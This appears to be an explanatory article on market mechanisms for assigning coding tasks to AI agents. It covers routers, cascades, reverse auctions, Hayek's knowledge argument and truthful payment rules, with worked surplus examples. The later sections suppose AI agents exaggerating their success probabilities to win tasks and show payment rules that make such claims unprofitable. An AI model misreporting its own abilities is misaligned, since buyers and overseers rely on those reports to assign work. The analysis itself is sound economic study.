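# Market mechanisms for allocating work among AI agents, and the self-knowledge they assume

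## Assigning tasks to unlike AI agents: routers and auctions

Many AI systems can now attempt the same job, at very different prices and with different odds of success, so someone has to choose among them. Usually a central program, called a router, predicts which system will do best. In a market mechanism such as an auction, several systems instead bid for the task, and rules set in advance determine which one does the work and what the buyer pays.

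Much of the research uses software repair tasks, because the results are easy to check. Suppose a user reports that a Python library crashes whenever it reads the date 29 February. The maintainer has the report, the code and a suite of tests, and a repair counts as a success if the patched code passes every test. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real tasks of this kind from public code repositories.

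### One bug and three agents

Three agents could take the job. The budget agent runs Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model that buyers can host on their own machines. The mid-priced agent runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the premium agent runs Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic.

An agent in this sense is more than its model, which only turns text into text. To repair a library, the model needs a harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools, returns the result of each command and trims the conversation when it grows too long. An agent may also have a memory of earlier work, and it has an operator who pays for the computing and decides how many attempts to allow. All of this affects the result. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the same 50 bugs in two harnesses. The model fixed 37 with an interactive shell, where it could run the tests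 and revise its work. It fixed 24 in a harness that accepted only a single patch per attempt and didn't let it run anything, even with a second attempt allowed. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) restricted a model to a short working window of 20,480 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write and by which vendors bill. A harness that shortened old tool output and stepped in when work stalled raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169.

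Switching between well-made harnesses under ordinary conditions usually changes the success rate much less, but it can still change the cost a lot. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three production harnesses and found that switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. The cost of the same work differed between harnesses by under 10% for some models and by three to four times for another. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found a fortyfold gap in tokens per solved task between open-source harnesses whose success rates were within 8 percentage points of each other, though part of that gap may come from how each harness counts tokens. A buyer who knows only which model an agent uses therefore knows rather little about what the agent will spend.

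Three quantities are enough to compare the agents: the value V of a working repair to the buyer, the probability p that the agent succeeds, and the cost c of the attempt. The expected gain from giving an agent the task is its surplus, Vp − c. Economists call the total surplus from an allocation its welfare, regardless of who ends up with the money.

The table below sets V at $10. The probabilities are rounded success rates that Liu and Han measured for the three models in one harness, Anthropic's Claude Code. The hard bugs are those that human annotators expected to take an experienced engineer more than an hour. The costs are invented, but the twelvefold gap between the lowest and highest is based on *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly twelve times as much as Kimi-K2.5 over the same 7,080 coding tasks.

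| Agent | Cost c | p, ordinary bug | Surplus | p, hard bug | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $0.25 | 0.70 | $6.75 | 0.23 | $2.05 |
| Mid-priced | $0.50 | 0.83 | $7.80 | 0.52 | $4.70 |
| Premium | $3.00 | 0.95 | $6.50 | 0.81 | $5.10 |

The mid-priced agent should get the ordinary bug and the premium agent the hard one. If the buyer values a repair at more than about $21, the premium agent is the best choice for the ordinary bug too. But the probabilities in the table are averages over many bugs. The budget agent's chance of fixing the bug in the date parser may be close to one or close to zero, and the buyer cannot tell which from the table.

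### Choosing from the center

The simplest central method, a fixed choice, sends every task to the same agent. It is often hard to beat by much. A buyer who always used the mid-priced agent would lose nothing on the ordinary bug and 40 cents on the hard one.

A trained router makes a prediction for each task. *RouteJudge* (2026) describes some routers that compare a new request with examples where the models' results are known, then rate each model by its results on similar examples. Others train a classifier. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) brings together ten routing systems, including the commercial service OpenRouter. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) writes the usual decision between two models as a comparison of p − λc, where λ converts dollars into units of success probability. When λ is 1/V, this is the surplus rule divided by V, so a router of this type and a buyer with the table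 above solve the same problem.

Such a router is limited by the text it reads. Son and colleagues point out that, of two similar bug reports, one may require fixing a typo and the other rewriting several modules. Their own router lets the cheap model work for a few steps, has a second trained model read the record of those steps, and then either lets the cheap model continue or starts a stronger one from scratch. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model, the area under the curve of success against cost was 0.780, compared with 0.627 when the same router saw only the report. The early steps evidently contain information, missing from the report, about how well the model suits the task.

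A language model can also act as an orchestrator, which splits up the task and chooses the workers. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes central control, by an orchestrator model or a fixed sequence of steps, as the dominant design. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), for example, the Conductor model writes a list of steps, each naming a subtask in plain language, the worker that should do it, and the earlier results that the worker may see. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trains a small model for a similar role, with rewards for good outcomes, efficiency and respect for the user's preferences. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a product that puts the orchestrator and its pool of expert models behind a single interface, so that they look like one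 model to the customer.

A cascade avoids most of the predicting. It tries a cheap agent first, checks the result, and calls a more expensive agent only if the check fails. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by replaying recorded runs of a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and a larger one, GLM-4.7. Every task started on the small model and moved to the large one after a failure or a timeout. Compared with using the large model for everything, the cascade cut computing cost by 16.4%. The share of solved tasks rose slightly, from 71.2% to 73.4%, because the small model fixed a few bugs that the large one did not. A router given human annotators' difficulty rating for each task in advance saved 17.9%. The cascade was slower, taking an average of 84.5 minutes per task instead of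 41.6.

Two features of that experiment matter for any comparison with auctions. The router had the difficulty labels but no information about which model would succeed, so better information could save more than 17.9%. The cascade used the benchmark's own tests to determine when to escalate, which a buyer without a reliable test could not do.

Where the test exists, a cascade can do better than a single agent. Suppose the budget agent in the example tries the ordinary bug first, and the premium agent takes over if it fails. The expected cost is $0.25 plus 30% of $3.00, or $1.15. The pair succeeds at least as often as the premium agent alone, so the surplus is at least $9.50 − $1.15 = $8.35, more than any single agent offers. This ignores the cost of waiting and of running the test.

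### Letting the agents bid

In a reverse auction, sellers, here the AI agents, compete to do a job for a buyer. The buyer announces the task, the agents bid, and the buyer pays the winner for doing the work. The main design choice is how the payment depends on the bids.

The simplest case is a job that every bidder is certain to complete. Say three agents could do it at costs of $1, $2 and $4. Under the second-price rule, the lowest bidder wins and receives the runner-up's bid. If all three bid their costs, the $1 agent wins and receives $2. Its bid determines whether it wins but not how much it receives, which is why economists regard honest bidding as the best strategy under this rule.

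Under the pay-your-bid rule, also called first-price, the winner receives what it asked for. An agent that asks only for its cost makes no profit, so agents add a margin. A wider margin brings more profit from each win but fewer wins, and the right margin depends on a guess about rivals. If the $1 agent expects its nearest competitor to ask for $3, it may ask for $2.50 and lose the job to the agent whose cost is $2. Gemp and colleagues study the reverse case, in which agents buy the right to work on a task and bid less than it is worth to them. Both practices are called bid shading.

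When work may fail, the buyer needs to know more than each agent's price. Suppose the buyer pays only if the repair passes its tests. An agent then breaks even by bidding c/p, because its successes must cover the cost of its failures. For the ordinary bug, the three break-even bids are about $0.36, $0.60 and $3.16. The budget agent bids lowest, but the mid-priced agent has the higher surplus. Choosing on price alone ignores what the buyer loses each time the bug stays unfixed.

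*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having each bidder state both a success probability p and a cost c. The buyer computes Vp − c for each bid and gives the task to the highest scorer, or to nobody if no score is positive. After checking the work, the buyer credits the winner with V for a success or nothing for a failure, and subtracts the runner-up's score in either case. On the ordinary bug, the mid-priced agent would receive $3.25 if it succeeded and owe $6.75 if it failed. That averages $1.55, or $1.05 after costs of $0.50, which equals the gap between the agent's own surplus and the runner-up's. An agent that exaggerates its chances can win tasks it should have lost, but it loses money on them on average.

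### From sensor networks to language models

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) proposed bidding as a way to assign tasks in networks of cooperating computers. A machine with a task to assign, called the manager, broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline. Idle machines that qualify send bids, and the manager awards the contract. A contractor may split its task and become a manager in turn. In Smith's main example, the machines track vehicle traffic across a large area. A manager requests sensor data, the bidders reply with their positions and sensors, and the manager picks a set that covers its territory. Smith credits an earlier system with a simpler version, in which a bid reported only a machine's spare memory. The contract net had no prices or payments. Its machines shared a goal, so a bidder had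 no incentive to misdescribe itself.

Market-oriented programming introduced prices in 1993, when Wellman's *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* treated a planning problem as a small artificial economy whose consumers and producers were program modules. In Wellman's system, WALRAS, every good has its own auction. Each agent sends the auction a curve that states how much it would buy or sell at any given price, and the auction finds the price at which supply meets demand. When one price changes, agents revise their bids for other goods, and the process repeats until the bids stop changing. The resulting allocation is the plan. The agents pursue their own interests, but each producer computes its bids from an exact formula for what it can make from given inputs.

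Interest in bidding has returned with agents built on language models. Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025) proposed *COALESCE*, a framework in which such agents outsource subtasks to one another. They warned that older protocols suit these agents poorly because their skills are hard to specify and their results are uncertain. Later designs differ in where the estimate behind a bid comes from. *Agora* (2026) asks each agent how confident it is, corrects the answer with a calibration step, and subtracts a charge for cost and delay. In *IEMAS* (2026), the auction platform predicts each agent's cost and performance itself, and so does much of what a central router does. Gemp and colleagues leave the language models unchanged and give each agent a small, separately trained network that sets its bids.

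They all need such an estimate because a language-model agent has no list of the bugs it can fix, whereas a machine in Smith's network could look up which sensors it had. Fradkin and Krishnan describe the new good for sale as "heterogeneous cognitive labor", whose quality and cost depend on the model, the context and the tools. Before any work starts, they ask each model to forecast the probability that it will complete the task correctly in one attempt and the number of tokens it will use, and its bid is built from those forecasts.

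Such a forecast can be sincere but wrong. Suppose the budget agent mistakes the hard bug for an ordinary one and honestly reports a 70% chance of success. Its score of $6.75 beats the premium agent's $5.10, so it wins the task. But its true surplus is $2.05, which makes the allocation $3.05 worse than it could have been. An auction of this kind therefore raises two separate questions, whether agents know their own chances and costs, and whether they will report what they know even when a false report might pay better.

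## Why prices might beat a central router

The case for an auction rests on four claims. An agent's cost and its fit for the work vary from task to task. The agent or its operator has some information about both that the router lacks. A bid conveys this information with little overhead, and a buyer who receives it assigns the work better.

MarketBench provides evidence of this variation. GPT-5.2 did best of the six models tested, fixing 37 of the 50 bugs. Fradkin and Krishnan calculate that choosing a successful model for each bug, wherever there was one, would have fixed 42. Part of that gap is luck, because a model may fix a bug on one run and miss it on the next, and choosing with hindsight takes advantage of every lucky run. Still, average success rates don't show which model to choose for those five bugs.

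### Knowledge of time and place

The claim that agents hold information of their own has a long history in economics. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could ever have that information, though he agreed that if all the relevant facts were in one place, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic. Much of the relevant knowledge is of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine that is idle this week or a ship about to sail half empty. Such facts can't be conveyed to a center through statistics, because compiling statistics means counting together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be decisive.

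Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". Such people know little about the rest of the economy, but prices provide the information they need about it. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere begin to economize, without needing to know which of the two happened.

A router's table of success rates is a statistic in Hayek's sense, because it groups the bug in the date parser with hundreds of others that have the same difficulty rating. If the budget agent repaired the same parser last week and its operator kept the notes, the agent has the local knowledge of Hayek's "man on the spot", and its chance of success may be far above its average. Its bid could reflect that higher chance, which the table does not show.

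Hayek also conceded that a committee of experts might well hold the best general, scientific knowledge, so the dispute is over which kind of knowledge matters more. A model's average skill at repairing Python code is general knowledge that anyone can measure with a benchmark. Hayek added that planning would be much easier if conditions didn't change. Routing is also easier under stable conditions, but conditions change whenever a vendor releases a new model or an operator changes a harness.

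The analogy is weakest on self-knowledge, the point that matters most for AI. Hayek's shipper knows that the hold is half empty. The theory assumes that a language model has comparable knowledge of its own chances of success, an assumption that experiments must test.

### Two agents and one task

Fradkin and Krishnan turn the argument into a small model, which they call an "intuition pump". A buyer gains V if a task of difficulty d gets done. Agent H is strong and expensive, and agent L is weaker and cheap. Each agent has a baseline capability a, which is higher for H, and a random draw ε for how well it suits this particular task. An agent succeeds if a + ε is at least d.

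A buyer who sees only the difficulty can work out each agent's average chance of success, p = 1 − F(d − a), where F(x) is the probability that the draw is no greater than x. In the model, however, each agent observes its own draw before bidding, so it knows for certain whether it will succeed.

The buyer pays only for success, so an agent that will fail would lose its costs at any price and doesn't bid. An agent that will succeed breaks even by bidding its cost. The buyer takes the lowest bid below V. L therefore gets every task it can do, H gets those that only H can do, and tasks that neither can do go unassigned.

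Suppose V is $10, L costs $1 and has a 50% chance of success, and H costs $4 and has an 80% chance, with the two chances independent. Either agent can do 40% of the tasks (0.5 × 0.8), only H can do another 40%, only L can do 10%, and neither can do the remaining 10%. The table shows the surplus in dollars for each case.

| Who can do the task | Probability | L alone | H alone | Both in parallel | Market |
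|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Only H | 0.4 | −1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Only L | 0.1 | 9 | −4 | 5 | 9 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −1 | −4 | −5 | 0 |
| Expected surplus | | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6.90 |

With these numbers, the three rules that don't use the agents' knowledge each earn $4. The market earns 0.4 × 9 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 = $6.90.

Proposition 1 in MarketBench generalizes the table. If V exceeds both costs, the market never does worse than L alone, H alone or both in parallel. It does strictly better if the alternative has any chance of picking the wrong agent, paying a redundant one or paying for an attempt that can't succeed. The proof compares the columns row by row. For example, the market's gain over H alone is V + c_H − c_L when only L is able, c_H − c_L when both are, and c_H when neither is. In this example, the expected gain is 0.1 × 13 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 =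 $2.90.

The whole gain comes from information. A router that could see both draws would make the same assignments and earn the same $6.90, so the proposition compares a market that uses the draws with rules that don't have access to them. It favors auctions only if bidding gets information from the agents that a router could not obtain another way.

### What a cascade achieves without self-knowledge

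The proposition also leaves out the cascade, in which the buyer tries L first and calls H only if L's work fails. If the buyer has a free and reliable test of the work, the pair succeeds on 90% of the tasks. The buyer always pays L's $1 and pays H's $4 half the time, so the expected surplus is 9 − 1 − 0.5 × 4 = $6.

So the cascade captures $2.00 of the market's $2.90 advantage, although neither agent knows anything about itself. The remaining $0.90 is the expected cost of failed attempts. The cascade wastes $1 on L when only H can do the task (probability 0.4) and $5 on both agents when neither can (probability 0.1), which gives 0.4 × $1 + 0.1 × $5 = $0.90.

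The market's lead depends on how the agents' abilities overlap. If the average chances stay the same but H can do everything that L can, 0.2 of the tasks are beyond both agents. The market then earns 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 = $6.30 and the cascade earns 8 − 1 − 2 = $5, so the market's lead grows from $0.90 to $1.30. Self-knowledge is worth most where many tasks are beyond every agent or failed attempts are expensive. It is also worth more when time is short, because a cascade makes its attempts one after another.

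Like the cascade, a market that pays by result has to test work, but it runs fewer tests. In the original example, the market tests 0.9 pieces of work per task and the cascade tests 1.5. An expensive test would therefore raise the cascade's costs more than the market's, and an unreliable one would hurt both.

### When the agents misjudge themselves

Perfect self-knowledge is a strong assumption. A weaker one is that each agent, when asked whether it can do the task, answers yes or no and is right with probability q, whether the truth is yes or no. The two agents' errors are independent. The buyer takes the answers at face value, using L if L says yes, H if only H says yes, and nobody if both say no.

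L says yes on half the tasks, whatever q is, because 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5. It says yes and succeeds on a fraction 0.5q of all tasks, so it contributes 10 × 0.5q − 1 × 0.5 = 5q − 0.5 to the surplus.

The other half of the tasks go on to H. H says yes with probability 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q, and both says yes and succeeds with probability 0.8q. It contributes 0.5 × [8q − 4(0.2 + 0.6q)] = 2.8q − 0.4.

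Together the agents earn 7.8q − 0.9 dollars, which is the $6.90 from before if their answers are perfect (q = 1). The market overtakes the fixed rules, which earn $4, at a q of about 0.63, and the cascade, which earns $6, at about 0.88. If the answers are coin flips (q = 0.5), the market earns only $3, less than the fixed rules, because a quarter of the tasks go unassigned by chance.

If q is 0.6 and the buyer knows it, the buyer can do better than the $3.78 that comes from taking the answers at face value. A yes from L raises L's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, which makes L worth $5. After a no from L, the buyer can use H without asking it anything, which is worth $4 on average. This approach yields $4.50. The result supports Fradkin and Krishnan's remark that agents need only a signal that adds something to what the buyer already knows. But the buyer has to know q, so somebody has to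 keep a record of past answers.

Adding such answers to a cascade helps less. L is so cheap that the cascade should try it first whenever its chance of success is above 0.2. When L answers no, that chance falls to 1 − q, so a no changes the order only if L's answers are right more than 80% of the time.

### Prices when each agent can take one task

With a single task, a bid does little more than help the buyer choose an agent. Hayek's tin price did something else: it told people that others had a use for what they were using. The same need arises when there are several tasks and each agent can take only one. Suppose two agents would produce these surpluses, in dollars:

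| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 | 8 |
| Agent B | 7 | 2 |

A router that gives task 1 to the agent best at it picks A, which leaves B with task 2, for a total of $11. Swapping the tasks yields $8 + $7 = $15. A is better at both tasks, but B does task 2 badly, so the total is higher when A takes task 2.

If the right to do task 1 costs $3 and task 2 is free, A would keep $9 − $3 = $6 on task 1 and $8 on task 2, so it chooses task 2. B would keep $4 on task 1 and $2 on task 2, so it chooses task 1. Any charge between $1 and $5 has the same effect. An auctioneer could find such a charge without either agent learning anything about the other. The auctioneer would start at zero, where both agents want task 1, and raise the charge until A switches to task 2, just above $1.

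In *The Assignment Game I*, Shapley and Shubik proved that such prices always exist when each participant takes exactly one partner, and that they lead the participants to the assignment with the highest total. If someone has two equally good options, the tie may need to be broken with care. Heckman (2023), in *Notes on "Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities"*, works through a version with workers and firms, where each firm needs to know only the wages and what each worker would produce for it. Heckman stresses that no simple ranking gives the best assignment. In one example, worker 1 would produce 1 at the first firm and 9 at the second, and worker 2 would produce 2 and 11. Worker 1 is relatively better suited to the second firm, at 9 to 1 against 5.5 to 1, but the best assignment sends worker 1 to the first firm, for a total of 12 instead of 11. The best assignment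 depends on opportunity cost, the value of what each worker would otherwise be doing.

Unlike a worker, an AI agent can be copied. If A can run twice, it should do both tasks, for a total of $17. The charge on task 1 is then unnecessary, and each task can go to the agent with the highest surplus. Similarly, the total in Heckman's example rises from 12 to 20 when both workers may join the second firm.

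Copying an agent weakens the case for scarcity prices but doesn't remove it. In the example, the second copy of A adds only 17 − 15 = $2, so it isn't worth running if it raises costs by more than that. Costs might well rise that much if A's operator has one machine and the copies slow each other down, or if a vendor limits how many requests a customer may send. For a commercial model with spare capacity, the price of computing is already part of c, and a separate price for the agent's attention would add little. Scarcity prices matter more for self-hosted models, during peak demand, and for an agent whose notes or access its operator won't duplicate.

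### How much the agents have to communicate

The buyer can also use the $3 charge to check that B should do task 1. This requires knowing that B gains at least as much as A from having task 1 instead of task 2. The buyer could ask for all four surpluses, or it could ask just two yes-or-no questions, whether A's gain is at most $3 and whether B's is at least $3. A's gain is $1 and B's is $5, so both agents answer yes, which proves that the assignment is best.

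Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, showed that when participants' values are private, any exchange of messages that finds the best allocation also reveals supporting prices, at which each participant would choose what it has been given. The result holds even if everyone is truthful, so it does not depend on incentives. In a survey chapter, Segal presents it as a formal version of Hayek's insight. A central router that collects private information and finds the best allocation has therefore, in effect, discovered supporting prices, whether or not any money changes hands.

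The number of prices needed depends on how agents value the tasks. If the tasks are substitutes for each agent, so that a higher price for one never makes an agent less interested in another, one price per task is enough. If agents may value combinations of tasks in any way, there must be a price for every combination, or 2^L − 1 prices for L tasks. With 30 tasks, that is more than a billion prices.

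Settling for an approximate answer may not help. With two bidders, selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder always captures at least half of the possible surplus. Nisan and Segal proved that with 40 items, any method guaranteed to do better needs at least 16 gigabytes of messages. Software could send that in minutes, but by the same formula 60 items would need about 15 million gigabytes. The agents would also have to work out what all the combinations of items are worth to them. These are worst cases, and Nisan and Segal say designers should focus on narrower classes of preferences rather than give up.

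For separate tasks, a bid is only two numbers, a probability and a cost, though the information behind it may fill an agent's memory. Fradkin and Krishnan's essay *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)* gives the example of a research conversation that began three weeks ago, has branched four times and has gone through dozens of rounds of compression. A router would need much of that context to decide who should take the next step. But an outside agent would also need it to bid. A reader of the essay pointed out that this gives an agent that already holds the context an advantage over any newcomer, which would have to pay for the handover.

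A router reads a task once, whereas ten bidders must each read it. Fradkin and Krishnan's own trial market used 5.82 million tokens where a single model used 4.37 million, partly because several models inspected each task before one of them got it. For a small job, the extra reading can cost more than choosing a better agent would save. Another reader cited Ronald Coase's argument that firms exist because using a market has its own costs, and suggested groups of agents that assign work internally by order and bid only for outside contracts. Shalizi's note *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?* (2025) raises the possibility that replacing a planner with markets swaps an impossible knowledge problem for unbearable transaction costs for everyone. Shalizi calls this a "seriously underbaked thought", but it fits bidding, where the total cost of reading grows with the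 number of bidders.

### Few models, and an operator who can watch them

The economy Hayek described had millions of participants. There are only a handful of leading AI models, and a company that runs all of them can record everything they do, so it is unclear what information a model would have that the company lacks.

Fradkin and Krishnan give two replies. One is that even with full access to a model, nobody can fully predict from a task description whether it will succeed or how many tokens it will use. This is true, but the argument also needs the agent to predict these things better than the router, and the reply doesn't show that it can. A model's weights determine its performance, but the model can't work out its performance from them, just as people can't work out their health from the genes that influence it.

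The stronger reply is that an agent's operator may know things the buyer doesn't. When they are different companies, the buyer may be unable to see the agent's harness, tools and memory. The operator may also have a private record of similar repairs or a discount on computing. This is ordinary private commercial information, and the operator can write bidding software that uses it even if the model has no insight into itself.

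The case for prices therefore depends a good deal on who owns the agents. If different companies own them, it resembles the usual case for competitive tendering. Inside one company, the router can have the operator's records, so prices help only to the extent that a model can detect something about its own chances of success that an outside predictor with the same records cannot.

### Moving the knowledge to the center

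AI may also undermine Hayek's premise directly, by making local knowledge easier to collect and use. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI turns know-how that once stayed in people's heads into data and model weights, which a center can copy at almost no cost, and that it increases the amount of information a center can process. They recall Mrs. Fields Cookies, where in the 1980s headquarters used a system to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

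Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, and compares who should own the assets that the managers work with. If a manager's knowledge cannot move, the manager should own the assets. The manager of a café who owns the ovens keeps some income if the partnership breaks down, and so has more reason to learn the neighborhood's tastes. Once the knowledge can move, the answer depends on two quantities. One, λ, is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort. The other, α, is the share of the return under a partnership with headquarters that a manager could achieve alone. With N similar managers and a headquarters that can handle K of them, central ownership is sure to be better if

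λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten managers, an α of 0.5, and a headquarters that can handle five of them, the formula guarantees that central ownership is better only if joint direction multiplies returns by more than 3.2. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, the threshold falls to 1.6.

The model is about ownership and effort, not who should fix a bug, but the mechanism also applies to routing. The router that read the first few steps of a cheap model's attempt moved local knowledge to the center, and chose much better as a result. A router with access to every agent's logs and memory could move more of this knowledge. It would have to process those records, but language models are getting better at reading long records.

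Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that favor decentralization, some of which would persist in an economy run entirely by AI. Signals take time to travel, so a local system can sometimes react sooner than a distant one. Contracts cannot cover every contingency, so local agents may need the authority to act when something unforeseen happens. Rare cases leave little data for a central system to learn from, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to get better at handling them. Overall, they still expect considerably more centralization.

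Delay is rarely a decisive obstacle to assigning software repairs centrally, because the repairs take minutes or hours. The more serious obstacle is that an operator whose records give it an edge has little reason to share them with a router that also serves its rivals. Bidding lets the operator profit from its records while keeping most of their content private. If one company owns the agents, this obstacle disappears and the case for a central router looks strong.

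### Tasks that depend on one another

Prices can also fail for a purely mathematical reason. Suppose two tasks are to repair the date parser and rewrite its tests. One agent would gain $10 from doing both, because it has to understand the code only once, but nothing from doing either alone. A second agent would gain $8 from either task and can take only one. The best assignment gives both tasks to the first agent.

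No pair of charges supports giving both tasks to the first agent. To keep the second agent away, each task must cost at least $8, so the first agent would have to pay at least $16 for work worth $10 to it. Giving one task to the second agent doesn't work either. The other task would have no taker, so its charge would have to be zero. The second agent would switch to it unless its own task were also free, and if both were free, the first agent would want both. *The Economics of Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods* (Jagadeesan and Teytelboym, 2025) uses a similar example about apples and bananas, from which this one is adapted.

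Offering the two tasks as a single lot solves this, since the first agent would pay up to $10 for the lot and the second only $8. With many tasks, though, someone must decide which lots to offer, and every combination of tasks is a possible lot. *Why Prices Need Algorithms*, by Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, shows that richer price lists have limits too. Market-clearing prices on single items always exist when each buyer wants one item, but may not exist when buyers want pairs. Adding a public price for every pair does not restore the guarantee, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, but giving each buyer a separate price list does.

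They trace the failure to computation. If supporting prices on single items always existed, finding the best overall allocation would be little harder for a computer than working out what each buyer wants at given prices. For some kinds of preferences, it is known to be much harder (again under a standard assumption), so in some cases the prices cannot exist. A central router faces the same hard allocation problem and still has to learn what the combinations are worth, but it can accept a reasonable assignment without needing prices that make every agent content with it.

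Supporting prices can exist even when tasks are complements. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym's general condition is, roughly, that no two relevant bundles of goods may be substitutes in one respect and complements in another. Supporting prices exist, for example, when tasks form a chain, such as reproducing a crash, repairing the code and documenting the change. An agent may gain from doing neighboring steps together, but it gains from combining the first and last only if it also does the middle one. If each of three tasks is instead worth more alongside either of the others, supporting prices may not exist.

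## Payment rules that make honest bids the best bids

An auction relies on agents' reports to find the right agent, but an agent that earns money by winning may have reason to report something false. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that remove this incentive. A rule is incentive-compatible, or truthful, if an agent does best by reporting what it believes. In the strongest version, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other bidders do, so an agent doesn't need to guess their bids.

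Under the second-price rule, an honest bid is the best bid when every bidder is certain to complete the job and only costs are private. Take an agent whose cost is $2, and let r be the lowest rival bid, which the agent neither knows nor controls. If r is above $2, the agent wins with a bid of $2 and is paid r, for a profit of r − $2. Any other bid below r earns the same profit, and a bid above r loses the job. If r is below $2, a bid of $2 loses and the agent earns nothing, which is the best available result because any winning bid would bring a payment below the agent's cost. If r is exactly $2, the agent's profit is zero whether it wins or loses, so in all three cases no bid does better than $2.

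A buyer who values the job at V can also refuse all bids above V. If only one bid is below V, the winner receives V. The argument for honest bidding still holds, because V works like one more rival bid.

### Why a stated probability can't set the payment

Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, added a second private fact, each agent's probability of success. They begin with a simple scheme in which agents have no costs. The buyer asks each agent for its probability, picks the agent that reports the highest, and pays it a fixed fee if the work succeeds. Every agent will claim a probability of 1, because the claim improves its chance of winning and it pays no penalty for failing. The problem remains when agents have costs. If a company pays 200 for each completed project, a low-cost contractor gains by claiming to be reliable even if it rarely succeeds.

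The standard formula for more complicated auctions also fails here. It builds on work by Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, including Groves's *Incentives in Teams* (1973). It makes each participant's payoff rise and fall with the welfare of the whole group by paying the winner the amount by which its presence makes everyone else better off.

In the ordinary bug example, V is $10 and costs are ignored. The premium agent's 95% chance of success is worth $9.50 to the buyer and the mid-priced agent's 83% chance is worth $8.30, so the formula gives the premium agent $1.20. If the premium agent claims 100%, it receives $1.70 for the same work. The budget agent succeeds only 70% of the time, but against honest rivals it could claim 100% and collect $0.50 whether or not its patch works. If all three claim 100%, no agent earns anything and the buyer has to choose among three identical bids.

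In an ordinary auction, a bidder's private information affects only the bidder's own gain or loss. Here it also affects what the buyer gets. The formula calculates the buyer's benefit from the winner's own claim, so the winner is paid more if it claims more.

### Paying for the outcome

Porter and colleagues keep Groves's idea but replace the claimed probability in the payment with the observed outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The highest positive score Vp − c wins the task. The winner receives V × outcome − H, where H is the runner-up's score, or zero if no other score is positive. The losers receive nothing. Chen and colleagues later adapted this rule to language models.

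In effect, the winner buys the project for H, does the work at its own expense, and collects the full value if the work succeeds. The buyer gains H either way, because it pays V − H for a repair worth V if the work succeeds and collects H from the agent if the work fails. The agent therefore bears all the risk. The rule finds the best agent, but if that agent has no serious competitor, H is zero and the agent keeps all the surplus.

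The proof of truthfulness resembles the one for the second-price rule. Let s = Vp − c be the agent's own estimate of its surplus. If the agent wins, it receives Vp − H on average and incurs cost c, so its expected profit is Vp − H − c, or s − H. The agent's report determines whether it wins but does not affect H.

- If s is greater than H, winning is profitable. An honest report wins, and a report below H would give up the profit.
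- If s is less than H, winning would lose money on average. An honest report loses the auction, and a report above H would win an unprofitable task.
- If s equals H, winning and losing are both worth zero.

Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy. An honest agent never expects to lose money by taking part, although it may do so on a particular task.

### Five sellers and one task

Chen and colleagues simulated five sellers competing for a task worth 20. The table shows their figures, with the amounts treated as dollars.

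| Seller | Cost | Probability of success | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.80 | 0.95 | 5.25 |
| B | 12.80 | 0.88 | 4.81 |
| C | 12.00 | 0.73 | 2.62 |
| D | 10.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| E | 9.00 | 0.38 | −1.45 |

If all five are honest, A wins and H is B's surplus of $4.81. A receives 20 − 4.81 = $15.19 if it succeeds and owes $4.81 if it fails. A's unrounded probability of success is 0.9526, so its average payment is 19.05 − 4.81 = $14.24. After costs of $13.80, A's expected profit is $0.44, the difference between its surplus and B's.

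Suppose C claims it is certain to succeed. Its score rises to 20 − 12 = $8, which beats A's $5.25. C receives $14.75 if it succeeds and owes $5.25 if it fails. Its true probability of success is about 0.731, so its average payment is 0.731 × 20 − 5.25 = $9.37. After costs of $12, it expects to lose $2.63.

The loss may take time to show because C succeeds much more often than it fails. It makes $2.75 on each success and loses $17.25 on each failure. An operator who tried this on five such tasks would have a 21% chance of making a profit on every one.

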